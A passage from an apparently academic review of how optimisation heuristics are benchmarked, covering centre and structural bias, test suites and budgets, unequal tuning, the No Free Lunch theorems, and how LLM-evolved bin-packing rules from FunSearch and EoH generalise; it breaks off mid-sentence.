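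Centre bias is a separate fault from relabelling. Of the six algorithms that Camacho-Villalón and colleagues analysed, only the grey wolf and whale optimisers were centre-biased in Kůdela's test. Harmony search, an old method under a new name, scored almost exactly 1, which indicates no centre bias. Dropping the metaphor doesn't remove the bias. The Runge Kutta optimiser is centre-biased too, although its inventors complained in their abstract about "pseudo-novel" methods that mimic animals and offered theirs as a mathematical alternative.

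Kůdela's title claims more than the data support, because $R$ compares each method only with itself. Even after the shift, the Runge Kutta optimiser had smaller errors than plain differential evolution on 11 of the 13 functions. The threshold of 10 is also a convention, and it classes a method that scored 11.9 as biased but not one that scored 8.4. The survey does show that a good score on functions with central minima isn't evidence of a good method, since biased methods can get such scores and lose them after a modest shift.

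### Structural bias

Shifting a function shows whether an optimiser is drawn to where the minimum used to be. An optimiser could also favour the edges of the range, or another region where no test function has its minimum. In *Structural bias in population-based algorithms*, Kononova, Corne and colleagues (2014) proposed a test for any such built-in preference. They compare a biased algorithm to a tilted pinball machine, in which the balls keep rolling to the same side however well someone plays.

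The test uses a function $f_0$ that assigns an independent random number between 0 and 1 to every point. No region is better than any other, so an optimiser has nothing to learn from the values. Suppose it tries $N$ points, drawn independently from the same distribution, and the winner is the one with the lowest value. Each point has the same chance $1/N$ of winning, wherever it lies. If $q(A)$ is the probability that any one point falls in a region $A$, it follows that

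$$P(\text{winner in } A) = N \cdot \frac{1}{N} \cdot q(A) = q(A).$$

If the points are spread evenly over the range, the winners of many runs will be too. An unbiased optimiser should therefore return winners from all over the range, so any clustering comes from the optimiser.

The halving rule fails this test badly. In 23 steps it visits 24 points, including the start, and each is equally likely to have the lowest random value. After four steps, every coordinate stays within 6.25 of zero, wherever the rule started. So at least five runs in six return a point in that small central region.

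Kononova and colleagues found structural bias in a standard genetic algorithm and in particle swarm optimisation, which had no centre bias in Kůdela's later survey. They also proved that the population of a simplified genetic algorithm tends to cluster over time. Their theory predicts more bias in larger populations, which is a problem for designers, who often enlarge the population to make the search cover more ground.

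Researchers first judged the results mostly by eye. *Infeasibility and structural bias in Differential Evolution* (2019) describes plots in which each variable has its own line and a strong bias shows up as clusters of points along it. Researchers later used statistical tests, some of which were collected in a toolbox called BIAS. *Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation* (2026) mentions an alternative that uses symmetrical problems with two different low points, where an unbiased optimiser should favour neither side.

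A bad result on $f_0$ is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show how much the bias will worsen performance on a real problem. *Deep-BIAS* (2023) calls the relation between bias and performance "poorly understood". A good result is even less informative about quality, because an algorithm that only tries points at random would pass.

### Shifts, rotations and many instances

The obvious remedy for centre bias is to move the minimum, and modern suites usually rotate the functions as well. Without rotation, the variables in many functions are independent, so an optimiser can adjust them one at a time. Rotation mixes them. In the CEC 2017 suite, which comes from a yearly competition at the Congress on Evolutionary Computation, each problem has the form

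$$F(x) = f\big(M(x - o)\big) + F^*,$$

where $o$ moves the minimum, the matrix $M$ rotates the function and the constant $F^*$ raises all its values.

In *Sensitivity Analysis of the Transformation Using a Parameterized CEC 2017 Benchmark*, Sroka and Wierzchoń (2026) switched shifting, rotation and the added constant on and off separately, which gives eight versions of the suite. They tested a variant of the marine predators algorithm on 29 functions with 10 to 100 variables. Shifting generally made its results worse, while rotation alone caused no systematic decline and the added constant made little difference. The sensitivity to shifts is unsurprising, because the original marine predators algorithm is one of the 47 methods in Kůdela's study and has a ratio of 106. Yet its inventors had ranked it second of nine methods on the standard, shifted suite, so a centre-biased method can also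 do well on shifted functions, at least in a comparison run by its inventors.

If a benchmark shifts the minimum only once, developers can still fit their methods to the new position. BBOB, the suite of 24 functions on which van Stein and Bäck evolved their optimisers, therefore includes many instances of each function. BBOB is part of COCO, a software platform that runs the experiments and records the results. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) say in *COCO* that a typical suite on the platform has 5 to 15 instances per function, with the minimum moved at random. They treat its position as an irrelevant detail and average results over the instances.

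COCO also sets target values and counts the evaluations an algorithm needs to reach them. Most studies fix a budget of evaluations and compare the values reached within it, but halving the error may be trivial on one function and very hard on another. Hansen and colleagues argue in a companion paper on performance assessment that only counting evaluations to a target gives results with a plain meaning, such as "algorithm A is seven times faster than algorithm B".

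Counting evaluations also makes it possible to compare a fast but unreliable algorithm with a slow but steady one. If an algorithm reaches the target with probability $p$, and the user restarts it after every failure, the expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{success cost}] + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{failure cost}].$$

Suppose one algorithm succeeds on a third of the instances, using 2,000 evaluations for each success and stopping after 10,000 on each failure. Counting failed attempts, it needs an expected $2{,}000 + 2 \times 10{,}000 = 22{,}000$ evaluations per success. An algorithm that always succeeds after 15,000 evaluations is the better choice, although it is much slower than the first algorithm when the first succeeds.

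*BBOB Instance Analysis* (2022) mapped the minima of 500 BBOB instances in two dimensions and found "a clear skew towards the center", so an optimiser that starts near the middle still has a small advantage on average. According to *MA-BBOB* (2023), some BBOB functions restrict where the minimum can lie, mainly because moving it can change the function's character. *Randomness as Reference* (2025) criticises both classical and modern benchmarks because minima at or near the centre remain common in them.

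The CEC suites have less protection against overfitting. *SELECTOR* (2022) counts 28 problems in the 2013 suite, 30 in 2014, 15 in 2015 and 29 in 2017, with only one instance of each problem. *GPU Based Differential Evolution* (2024) explains that the organisers publish the shifts and rotations so that everyone solves the same problems. This makes results easy to compare, but a team that tunes its method on a suite and reports its score on the same suite has not tested the method on unseen problems.

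### Rankings that change with the suite and the budget

The CEC organisers have also changed the evaluation budget. For problems with ten variables, they allowed 100,000 evaluations in 2017, a million in 2020, and 200,000 in 2021 and 2022. A larger budget favours methods that explore for longer before settling.

Piotrowski, Napiorkowski and Piotrowska (2023), in *Choice of benchmark optimization problems does matter*, ran 73 optimisers, the oldest from the 1960s, on the CEC suites of 2011, 2014, 2017 and 2020. Almost all the methods that did best on the 2020 suite were moderate to poor on the older ones, including the real-world problems of 2011. The methods that did best on the older suites were more flexible. The 2020 suite has both fewer problems and larger budgets, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. Either way, a team that picked its suite after seeing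 the results could have presented quite different methods as the best.

The budget doesn't always matter so much. *Robust Differential Evolution via Nonlinear Population Size Reduction and Adaptive Restart* (2025) introduces an optimiser called ARRDE and compares it with its rivals over a range of budgets. The ranking hardly changed on the 2017 and 2022 suites but changed substantially on the 2020 suite. Results at several budgets are therefore more informative than a general warning. They can take a lot of computation, though, because some optimisers plan their run around the total budget. L-SHADE shrinks its population on a schedule, and the grey wolf optimiser reduces its noise to zero by the end. Stopping a long run early wouldn't show how well such methods perform when given a smaller budget, so they need a separate run for each budget.

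The largest comparison on BBOB, *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* (Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), found similar results. It tested 294 implementations on all 24 functions with 2, 5, 10 and 20 variables, in about 1.4 million runs. The small-budget results were taken from the full-length runs, which may put methods with a fixed schedule at a disadvantage at those budgets. On two of the ten-variable functions, a version of differential evolution led at small budgets and a version of CMA-ES overtook it later. Of two implementations of L-SHADE, one was better at small budgets and the other at large budgets with more variables, so a benchmark result for one implementation may not hold for another with the same name.

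Rankings also depend on how the results are summarised. Vermetten and colleagues tested algorithms on 96 combinations of function and number of variables. An older mathematical method, multi-BFGS, was among the top three on 26 of them, but came 14th when they averaged how far each algorithm fell short of the best. JADE, another relative of differential evolution, was in the top three on six combinations but came third by that average. Either could win a comparison, depending on whether the summary favours a specialist like multi-BFGS or something closer to a generalist like JADE.

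On one function, random search beat more than 30% of the algorithms over the course of a run. Some implementations lost to it on every two-variable function, probably because the code was faulty. A new optimiser compared only with these implementations would look excellent. Old ideas can also score well under new names. Cuckoo search did especially well in the study, and Camacho-Villalón and colleagues had already shown that it is a reformulated evolution strategy.

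### Unequal tuning

Most optimisers have parameters, such as population size or the strength of the random changes, and these can affect the results as much as the choice of method. Suppose somebody takes two copies of differential evolution, renames one, and tries 50 parameter settings for it on the test suite. If the other copy stays on its default settings, the renamed copy will probably score better, although the two are the same algorithm.

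The inventors of a new method can give it an unfair advantage without any bad faith, by adjusting their own program until it works and running the rivals as downloaded. Leaving every method on its defaults doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone may have chosen those defaults using the same test suite. Piotrowski and colleagues kept the settings proposed by each method's inventors because they wanted to test the original versions. Vermetten and colleagues used the software libraries' defaults because tuning so many methods would have taken too much computing. Both teams acknowledge that tuning could change their results.

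Tuning the competing methods is feasible in a smaller study. *METAFOR* (2025) introduces a framework for assembling optimisers from components and compares it with established methods. An automatic configuration tool tuned them all, using 10,000 trial runs each for CMA-ES and differential evolution, 30,000 for particle swarm optimisation and 50,000 for the new framework. The comparison also includes three methods on their default settings, so readers can see how much tuning helped.

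The budgets are unequal because the new framework has 104 parameters, while CMA-ES and differential evolution have fewer than 15 each. One can argue that a larger parameter space needs more trials, or that five times as many trials gave the new framework an unfair advantage. *METAFOR* reports the figures, so readers can decide for themselves.

Code evolution increases the imbalance because it fits an optimiser's structure, as well as its parameters, to the evaluator's functions when it generates, say, 100 optimisers and keeps the best.

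### BLADE

Code evolution would also produce centre bias without anybody intending it. If the evaluator's functions had their minima at the centre of the search space, a candidate that started there would score highest, and the system would keep it. The language model's training data may even include the standard functions and their solutions.

Using a standard suite as the evaluator also puts it to a use its designers didn't intend. Hansen and colleagues recommend COCO for validating a finished design. During development, they advise usually working with fewer functions, chosen to suit the algorithm and the question. Once a system has scored every candidate on BBOB, the suite can't independently validate the one it selects.

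van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *BLADE*, built a suite for optimisers written by language models that keeps the two stages apart. The search sees one set of instances, and the finished algorithms face another. For general-purpose optimisers, the recommended split is 20 training and 50 test instances from MA-BBOB, a generator that blends BBOB functions in varying proportions and places the minimum at random. For specialists, BLADE uses SBOX-COST, a revision of BBOB with minima spread over the whole range. It also includes design problems from optics, where the search can work on small, cheap versions and the final test on large ones.

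To demonstrate the suite, van Stein and colleagues compared five sets of instructions for LLaMEA. They ran each set ten times, with 100 candidates per run, and compared the best resulting algorithm with CMA-ES on the 50 test instances. The set that mixed requests to refine, start afresh and simplify produced the strongest algorithm, which ranked above CMA-ES.

BLADE deals well with central minima, and it places optima at random, so a memorised solution is useless. It also scores progress throughout a run, so a method's score doesn't depend only on its final value, although each run still has a fixed budget. BLADE only partly protects against overfitting, because the training and test instances in MA-BBOB are blends of the same 24 functions. Van Stein and colleagues themselves cite evidence that these blends may not be diverse enough for methods trained on them to work elsewhere.

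The algorithms were still tuned unequally. Each of the five winners was the best of up to 1,000 candidates, but the paper describes no tuning of CMA-ES, the only human-designed algorithm they were compared with. Van Stein and colleagues list more baselines and automatic parameter tuning as future work.

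## What the No Free Lunch theorems say about benchmarks

In the comparisons of the last section, the best optimiser often changed with the benchmark suite, and no optimiser could have beaten the others on every conceivable suite. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all optimisers perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions, so none does better than trying points at random. McDermott (2019) reports in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* that the paper and the report that preceded it had over 7,000 citations by early 2018. Some researchers cite the theorem to defend a new optimiser and others to argue that no algorithm can be generally useful, but it supports neither conclusion.

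### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $X$ be the finite set of points that an optimiser can try, and $Y$ the finite set of values that a function can return. In a delivery problem, a point is one possible route and its value is the length of that route. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all functions from $X$ to $Y$, of which there are $|Y|^{|X|}$. When algorithm $a$ has tried $m$ points of a function $f$, it has seen a list of $m$ values, $v(f,m,a)$. A performance measure $c$ turns this list into a number, such as the lowest value found. The theorem states that for any two algorithms $a$ and $b$, any $m$, any measure $c$ and any number $k$,

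$$\big|\{f\in\mathcal{F} : c(v(f,m,a))=k\}\big| \;=\; \big|\{f\in\mathcal{F} : c(v(f,m,b))=k\}\big|.$$

In words, $a$ scores $k$ on exactly as many functions as $b$ does. The two algorithms therefore have the same average, best and worst scores, and the same spread.

The theorem assumes that $X$ and $Y$ are finite, which is always true on a digital computer. It also assumes that the optimiser treats the function as a black box, so it receives only the values at the points it tries, without other information such as a slope or a formula. The theorem ignores running time.

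The theorem also counts only evaluations of distinct points. Many real optimisers return to points they have already tried, which can make them worse than random search even on average over all functions. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that revisiting points breaks the symmetry that makes all algorithms perform equally on average.

The most questionable assumption is that every function has the same weight in the average, however strange it is.

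### A proof on two points

Suppose that there are two points and two values, 0 and 1, and that high values are good. Algorithm A tries point 1 first and algorithm B tries point 2 first. There are only four possible functions:

| Function | Value at point 1 | Value at point 2 | A after one try | B after one try | Either after two tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
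| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

A loses to B on function 01 and beats it on function 10, so the averages are equal.

With more points, an algorithm can use the values found so far to choose the next point, but this doesn't help. A deterministic algorithm always starts at the same point. For any list of $m$ values, the first value determines which point it tries second, the first two determine the third, and so on. The list therefore fixes the $m$ points that the algorithm tries and the function's value at each of them. The values at the other $|X|-m$ points can be anything, so $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ functions produce this list. That number is the same for every algorithm, so each list occurs equally often for all of them, and they tie on any score calculated from the lists. An algorithm that makes random choices is a mixture of deterministic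 ones, so it ties too.

McDermott credits Joseph Culberson with a more intuitive explanation. Choosing a function at random from all possible functions is the same as drawing each value at random when the algorithm first evaluates that point, which is how the function $f_0$ in the test for structural bias worked. Three rising values in a row are then no evidence that the next will be higher. As Wolpert and Macready point out, an algorithm that always moves to the lowest neighbouring point is then as good at finding a maximum as one that always moves to the highest.

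### Which sets of problems produce a tie

Nobody needs to optimise all possible functions, and in 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved a sharper version of the theorem that applies to smaller sets. A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling any member's values among the points always gives a function in the set. All algorithms perform equally well on a set, by every performance measure, if and only if the set is closed under permutation (again with equal weights).

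In the two-point example, the only shuffle is a swap, which turns 01 into 10 and leaves 00 and 11 unchanged. A closed set must therefore contain both 01 and 10 or neither. Of the 15 non-empty sets of functions, 7 are closed. The set {00, 01} is not closed, and on it B averages 1/2 after one try while A averages 0.

Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, derived the share of closed sets for any number of points and values:

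$$\frac{2^{\binom{|X|+|Y|-1}{|X|}}-1}{2^{|Y|^{|X|}}-1}.$$

With two values, the share shrinks very quickly as points are added:

| Points | Closed sets | All non-empty sets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 15 | 47% |
| 3 | 15 | 255 | 6% |
| 4 | 31 | 65,535 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 511 | about 10⁷⁷ | about 10⁻⁷⁴ |

McDermott, following Whitley and Watson, objects to the conclusion that the theorem almost never applies in practice, because real problems are not a random draw from all possible sets of problems. Any particular set, including the one people actually have, is extremely improbable under such a draw.

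Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, based on which points are neighbours. For example, two delivery routes might count as neighbours if swapping two stops turns one into the other. If a single swap never turns the shortest route into the longest in any problem in a set, the set can't be closed under permutation, because some shuffle of the route lengths would make the shortest and longest routes neighbours. A limit on the number of local minima (points that are better than all their neighbours) can rule out closure in the same way.

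Breaking the tie between algorithms guarantees only that some of them differ on some performance measure, possibly by very little. Igel and Toussaint call this a "free appetizer". The guarantee doesn't identify which algorithm to use.

The optimisers in the last section work on continuous variables, where the theorem mostly fails. Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud, the first to examine this case, concluded that no such theorem holds. In *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (2014), Alabert, Caballero and colleagues found a gap in Auger and Teytaud's proof but reached nearly the same result with fewer assumptions. Optimisers can still tie if the values at all points are independent random numbers, but such a function is too erratic to integrate. For random functions that can be integrated and have finite variance, Alabert and colleagues showed that optimisers tie only if the functions are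 essentially constant.

Rowe, Vose and Wright dispute the negative conclusion in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*. They state the theorem as a symmetry between functions, without probabilities, and in that form the theorem holds on any domain. The two results are compatible if the symmetry exists but no usable probability distribution preserves it. The dispute has little practical effect because computers store only finitely many numbers.

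### "Better" refers to a distribution of problems

Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, dropped the assumption that all functions are equally likely. They proved that the tie holds exactly when any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. In the two-point example, A's expected value after one try is $p(10)+p(11)$ and B's is $p(01)+p(11)$, so A's advantage is

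$$p(10)-p(01).$$

The question of which algorithm is better therefore has no answer until someone says how often each function occurs.

The same reasoning applies to packing rules and job schedulers, although these read their instances and so aren't black-box optimisers. With $D(x)$ as the probability of instance $x$ in future use, the difference between the expected scores of two algorithms is

$$V(A)-V(B)=\sum_x D(x)\,\big[s(A,x)-s(B,x)\big].$$

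A benchmark replaces $D$ with the mixture of instances its designers chose. Suppose A beats B by 3 points on instances like those in the benchmark but loses by 10 points on a kind the benchmark lacks. A is better on average only if the missing kind makes up less than 3/13, or about 23%, of the instances encountered in practice. Adding more instances like those already in the benchmark would measure the 3-point lead more precisely but wouldn't reveal the 10-point loss.

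Wolpert and Macready say an algorithm performs well when it is aligned with the distribution of problems, and they warn against generalising from "a few sample problems". van Stein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on data from the BBOB suite do poorly on the CEC suites because the suites' functions have significantly different features. Partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem, they designed BLADE to test generalists and specialists separately.

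Code evolution fits its programs to the evaluator's instances, whether or not these resemble the instances the programs will later be used on. Researchers have also kept what worked and dropped what didn't, but they did so over decades and on problems from many users. An evolved program may have been tested on only a few dozen instances from one source.

### Whether the theorem justifies another optimiser

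Researchers who propose new metaheuristics often argue that since no algorithm is best on all problems, theirs must be best on some. McDermott quotes the claim, from a highly cited paper on a method called CRO, that "it can outperform all other metaheuristics when matched to the right problem type". He suspects that many authors cite the theorem to forestall criticism from reviewers, who sometimes bring it up without good reason.

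This argument would justify publishing any method. The halving rule from the last section, which never looks at a function's values, also ties with the best optimisers when performance is averaged over all functions, as long as it doesn't repeat a point. It must therefore beat them on some functions, but these may be functions that nobody will ever want to optimise. Under the theorem, a new method can still be worse than an existing one on every problem people have. A claim that it is a better specialist needs the same evidence as any other such claim.

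Some researchers also reason in the other direction and treat changing rankings as evidence for the theorem. One of McDermott's examples is a traffic simulation study in which different algorithms won different experiments. The study concluded that this proved the theorem valid in its field, but it had 42 experiments, far too few for the theorem to apply. The changing rankings in the last section don't confirm the theorem either. They show only that the suites differ.

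### Whether a generally useful algorithm is possible

The theorem rules out an algorithm that beats random search on every possible function. According to McDermott, some researchers had hoped for such an algorithm before 1997, and anyone who claimed to have one today would look like the inventor of a perpetual motion machine. The theorem still allows an algorithm that beats random search on every problem people care about, because it may do worse only on functions that never occur.

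It is easy to underestimate how many functions the No Free Lunch theorems average over. Woodward and Neil argued that the theorem applies to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, because renumbering the cities gives another valid problem. McDermott replies that they confused shuffling the cities with shuffling the lengths of the tours. Ten cities have about 3.6 million renumberings and 181,440 different tours. The number of ways to shuffle the lengths of those tours has about 875,000 digits. Almost none of these shuffles corresponds to any possible map, so an algorithm could do well on every travelling salesman problem without contradicting the theorem.

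Success on one kind of problem also doesn't have to mean worse performance on another. The theorem compares functions on the same set of points, so a good result on delivery routes implies nothing about results on aircraft wings. McDermott argues that decades of trial and error have already specialised general-purpose methods, such as genetic algorithms, to the broad and undefined class of problems people use them on. In bin packing, best fit performs well on many kinds of lists.

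Another argument is that real problems have short descriptions. Streeter (2003) proved in *Two Broad Classes of Functions* that the tie fails for functions whose descriptions are short enough. For example, a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2²⁰ strings of 20 bits takes 1,048,576 bits to write out in full. If the function just returns the first bit of the string, a program of at most 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, can compute it. Shuffling that function's values produces more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different functions, but there are fewer than $2^{8{,}001}$ programs of at most 8,000 bits. Almost none of the shuffled functions has such a short program, so the set of functions that do have one can't be closed under shuffling.

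*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to learning from examples. By a related theorem, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all possible ways of sorting data into two classes. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For a random string of bits, the probability that a program at least $k$ bits shorter can produce it is at most $2^{1-k}$, which is below one in 500,000 for $k=20$. But Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in several real datasets far below their original size, which would be almost impossible if all labellings were equally likely.

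Goldblum and colleagues found that networks tend to prefer simple patterns. They converted tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays, into images and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The networks still predicted well, although the images had no meaningful spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and even untrained language models favoured simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the No Free Lunch theorems are no argument against automating machine learning or science.

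Their experiments concern prediction, and simplicity isn't always enough for optimisation. Suppose one of the 2²⁰ strings is a password and a function returns 1 for it and 0 for all others. Each function has a short program, since the program only has to contain the password. But the set of all these functions is closed under permutation, so every algorithm needs the same average number of tries, about 524,000. A search can do better only if the values it has seen give information about the values it hasn't.

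Wolpert and Macready therefore insist that structure alone doesn't justify choosing a particular algorithm. To justify the choice in advance, someone must know the structure and build it into the algorithm. McDermott points out that an algorithm can exploit structure that nobody has defined. The makers of an evolved program often can't say which regularity in the instances it relies on, so only tests on instances from the intended use can show whether that regularity is present there.

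## The case of online bin packing

Online bin packing shows how an evolved program can exploit a regularity in its training instances, and what happens when that regularity is missing. In 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues presented bin packing as FunSearch's practical success, alongside its cap set results. Other researchers have since tested the evolved packing rules on thousands of new instances, analysed the code and built a much simpler rule that performs slightly better.

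### How a rule chooses a bin

In the online version of bin packing, items arrive one at a time. Each must go into a bin before the next arrives and cannot be moved afterwards. Assigning jobs to the computers in a data centre is a similar problem.

A packing rule can be written as a priority function, which scores every bin that has room for the arriving item, including a new, empty one. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, or into the oldest of the tied bins if there are several. Best fit gives the highest score to the bin with the least free space. First fit gives all bins the same score, so the item goes into the oldest bin that can hold it. The important quantity is usually the gap, which is the space left in the bin after the item goes in.

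A packing rule can do much better if it is designed for the item sizes that will arrive. *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics* (Özcan and Parkes, 2011) gives the example of bins that hold 6 and items of size 2 or 3. If a 2 arrives and then a 3, best fit puts both into one bin and leaves a gap of 1 that no item can fill. On average, it fills the bins to 92%. A rule that never mixes the two sizes fills almost every bin completely, because 2+2+2 and 3+3 both make 6. This rule must sometimes open a new bin while an old one still has room for the item, which best fit never does.

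### FunSearch's two rules

Romera-Paredes and colleagues started from best fit and evolved separate rules for two kinds of item list. The first kind comes from the OR-Library, a public collection of test problems. Each bin has a capacity of 150, and the item sizes are whole numbers spread evenly from 20 to 100. The training set had 20 generated lists of 120 items each. The test sets, OR1 to OR4, contain progressively longer lists.

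The second kind draws its item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a family of curves that fits many real scheduling problems. Each bin has a capacity of 100, the sizes cluster around 40, and only about one item in twelve is smaller than 20. Its training set had five lists of 5,000 items.

The results show the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound. No packing could use fewer bins than this bound, even if the whole list of items were known in advance.

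| Test lists | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The rule for the OR-Library lists, c12, consists of a series of conditions on the gap:

| Gap | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
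| 8 to 21 | between 0.9 and 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 60 arrives. Placing it in a bin with 65 free would leave a gap of 5, which scores 2, so c12 puts it there, as best fit would. Now suppose the only open bin has 75 free. Using that bin would leave a gap of 15, which scores 0.97, while a new bin would have a gap of 90, which scores 0.99, so c12 opens a new bin. Best fit would use the open bin and leave a gap too small for any later item, since the smallest items have size 20. Under c12, the bin with 75 free stays available for an item of 68 to 75, which would fill or nearly fill it, or for one of 20 to 53, which would leave room for another item.

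The new bin raises the bin count immediately, and the saving comes only if a better-fitting item arrives later. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, found that best fit beats c12 on lists of fewer than 90 items. On lists of 500 items, c12 needs 2.0% fewer bins on average.

The Weibull rule, c14, is much harder to follow. For an item of size $s$ and a bin with $b$ free, it computes

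$$f(b)=\frac{(c-b)^2}{s}+\frac{(s+1)\,b^2}{s^3},$$

where $c$ is the space in an empty bin. It then makes the score negative unless the item fits exactly. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

Because of that last step, a decision can depend on the order of the bins. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and two open bins can hold it, one with 45 free and one with 70 free. If the bin with 45 free comes first, the final scores are −77 for that bin, 51 for the bin with 70 free and 19 for a new bin, so c14 puts the item in the bin with 70 free. If the bin with 70 free comes first, the final scores are −26 for that bin, −51 for the bin with 45 free and 71 for a new bin, so c14 opens a new bin.

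### EoH

*Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes EoH, a system designed to get similar results with far less computing. The language model first describes the idea for a rule in words and then writes the code. EoH prompts it for a rule as different as possible from earlier ones, a variation on a shared idea, new parameter values or a simpler version. EoH trained on five Weibull lists of the same kind as those used for c14, but it needed only about 2,000 queries to GPT-3.5, compared with about a million samples for FunSearch.

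On new lists of 5,000 items, EoH's best rule and c14 both had an excess of 0.80%, against 4.08% for best fit. Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the lists and the capacity of the bins. With 1,000 items and bins that hold 500, c14 did worse than best fit (6.75% against 4.50%), while EoH's rule had an excess of 2.13%. They described the EoH rule's results as "excellent generalization performance to out-of-distribution instances". But the item sizes in every test came from a Weibull distribution, and each setting had only five lists.

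Later systems used the same tests. *In-the-loop Hyper-Parameter Optimization for LLM-Based Automated Design of Heuristics* (2024) also evolves its rules on five Weibull lists of 5,000 items. *X-evolve* (2025) reports results on the OR-Library and Weibull lists, and *HiFo-Prompt* (2025) bases a claim of "generalizability" on Weibull lists of various lengths and capacities, five per setting. Such comparisons can show which system best fits this family of lists, but not how its rules would do on other families.

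### Ten rules on 6,064 instances

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) ran a much broader test in *Beyond the Hype*, comparing five evolved rules with five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. The evolved rules were c12 and c14 (their FS1 and FSW), a second FunSearch rule called FS2, EoH's best rule, and EoC, which came from a version of EoH without the verbal descriptions. Some of the datasets were meant for offline packing, where the order of the items doesn't matter, so Sim and colleagues shuffled those items first.

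Best fit ranked first overall and came first or joint first on ten of the 12 datasets. The evolved rule c12 ranked second. The rule c14 came last on every dataset, using on average 113.21% more bins than the lower bound, against 5.85% more for best fit. It came last even on a dataset that, like its training data, had Weibull sizes and bins that hold 100, though the Weibull parameters were different.

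The original result still held on new lists of 5,000 items from c14's own distribution, where c14's excess was 0.69%, against 4.14% for best fit. The advantage is large and repeatable, but it applies to a very narrow class of lists.

The broader test also reversed the order of EoH and EoC. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, EoC did worse than EoH on all six sets of Weibull lists, with 3.23% against 0.80% at 5,000 items and 149% against 2.24% at 1,000. On the 12 datasets, EoC ranked fourth, ahead of EoH, and it was the best of all ten rules on the one Weibull dataset. Someone who used the original six sets to choose between the two for general use would have picked the one that did worse on the broader test.

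Sim and colleagues then tried to improve the evolved rules by tuning the constants in their code with irace, a standard tool. This changed the average excess over the 12 datasets by less than 3% in either direction. They suggest that the rules are so specialised that "no amount of tuning" can help. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because they tuned each rule on lists from its original distribution, which gives little evidence of what tuning on a new distribution could achieve.

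*RAISE* (2026) found the same weakness with other distributions. EoH wasted 5.2% of the space when item sizes were spread evenly and 6.3% when they followed a bell curve, while best fit wasted 1.7% and 2.8%. *RAISE* also introduces a system that looks for difficult instances during the search. The rules it evolved wasted an average of 1.7% over five unfamiliar distributions, so evolved rules can work well on a wider range of distributions than c14 does.

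Best fit's top ranking also depends on which 12 datasets were chosen, and few users will have items that resemble an even mixture of them.

### A map of the instances

An average over datasets doesn't show which lists suit which rule, so Sim and colleagues evolved lists to favor each rule. For each of the ten rules, an evolutionary algorithm started with random lists of items between 20 and 100 in size. It rearranged the items to find an order in which that rule needed fewer bins than any of the other nine. Rules often tie on the number of bins, so the algorithm used a finer measure that rewards well-filled bins to guide its search. It found 100 such lists for every rule except next fit, which keeps only one bin open at a time and never beat all nine other rules.

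They placed the resulting 900 lists on a map with a method called instance space analysis. It describes each list by numerical features, in this case ten selected from 209 that capture patterns in the sequence of sizes. The method then projects the lists onto a plane so that the features and the rules' performance change as steadily as possible from one side to the other. Similar lists end up close together, and colouring each point by the rule that performed best on that list shows where each rule does well.

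The evolved and hand-designed rules won in mostly separate regions, with some overlap in the middle. The lists won by c12 were in the same area as those won by best fit. Each of the three rules trained on Weibull lists had its own region. The map doesn't show how common the lists in a region are in practice, because the algorithm made 100 lists for every rule it could. It made 100 even for worst fit, which puts each item into the emptiest open bin and came first on none of the 12 datasets.

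Sim and colleagues also tested each rule on the 800 lists that other rules had won. FS2, which they had ranked eighth on the 12 datasets, now did best, coming within 2% of the winner on 78% of the lists. c12 did so on 77%, best fit on 53% and c14 on none. They think FS2 and c12 probably did well because all these lists had item sizes between 20 and 100, the range used to train both rules. FS2 therefore seemed to generalize well across lists that varied only in the order of the items, but poorly when the range of sizes also varied.

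### Two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez investigated why the evolved rules beat best fit. In c12, every gap from 8 to 21 scores less than a new bin, so the score differences within that range have no effect. They couldn't work out how c14 behaves from its code, so they ran it on 50,000 items and compared each decision with the one worst fit would have made. When both rules used an existing bin, they usually chose the same one. The main difference was that c14 often opened a new bin where worst fit would have left a gap of less than about 20.

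Both rules therefore behave roughly like a simpler one with two thresholds, $a$ and $b$:

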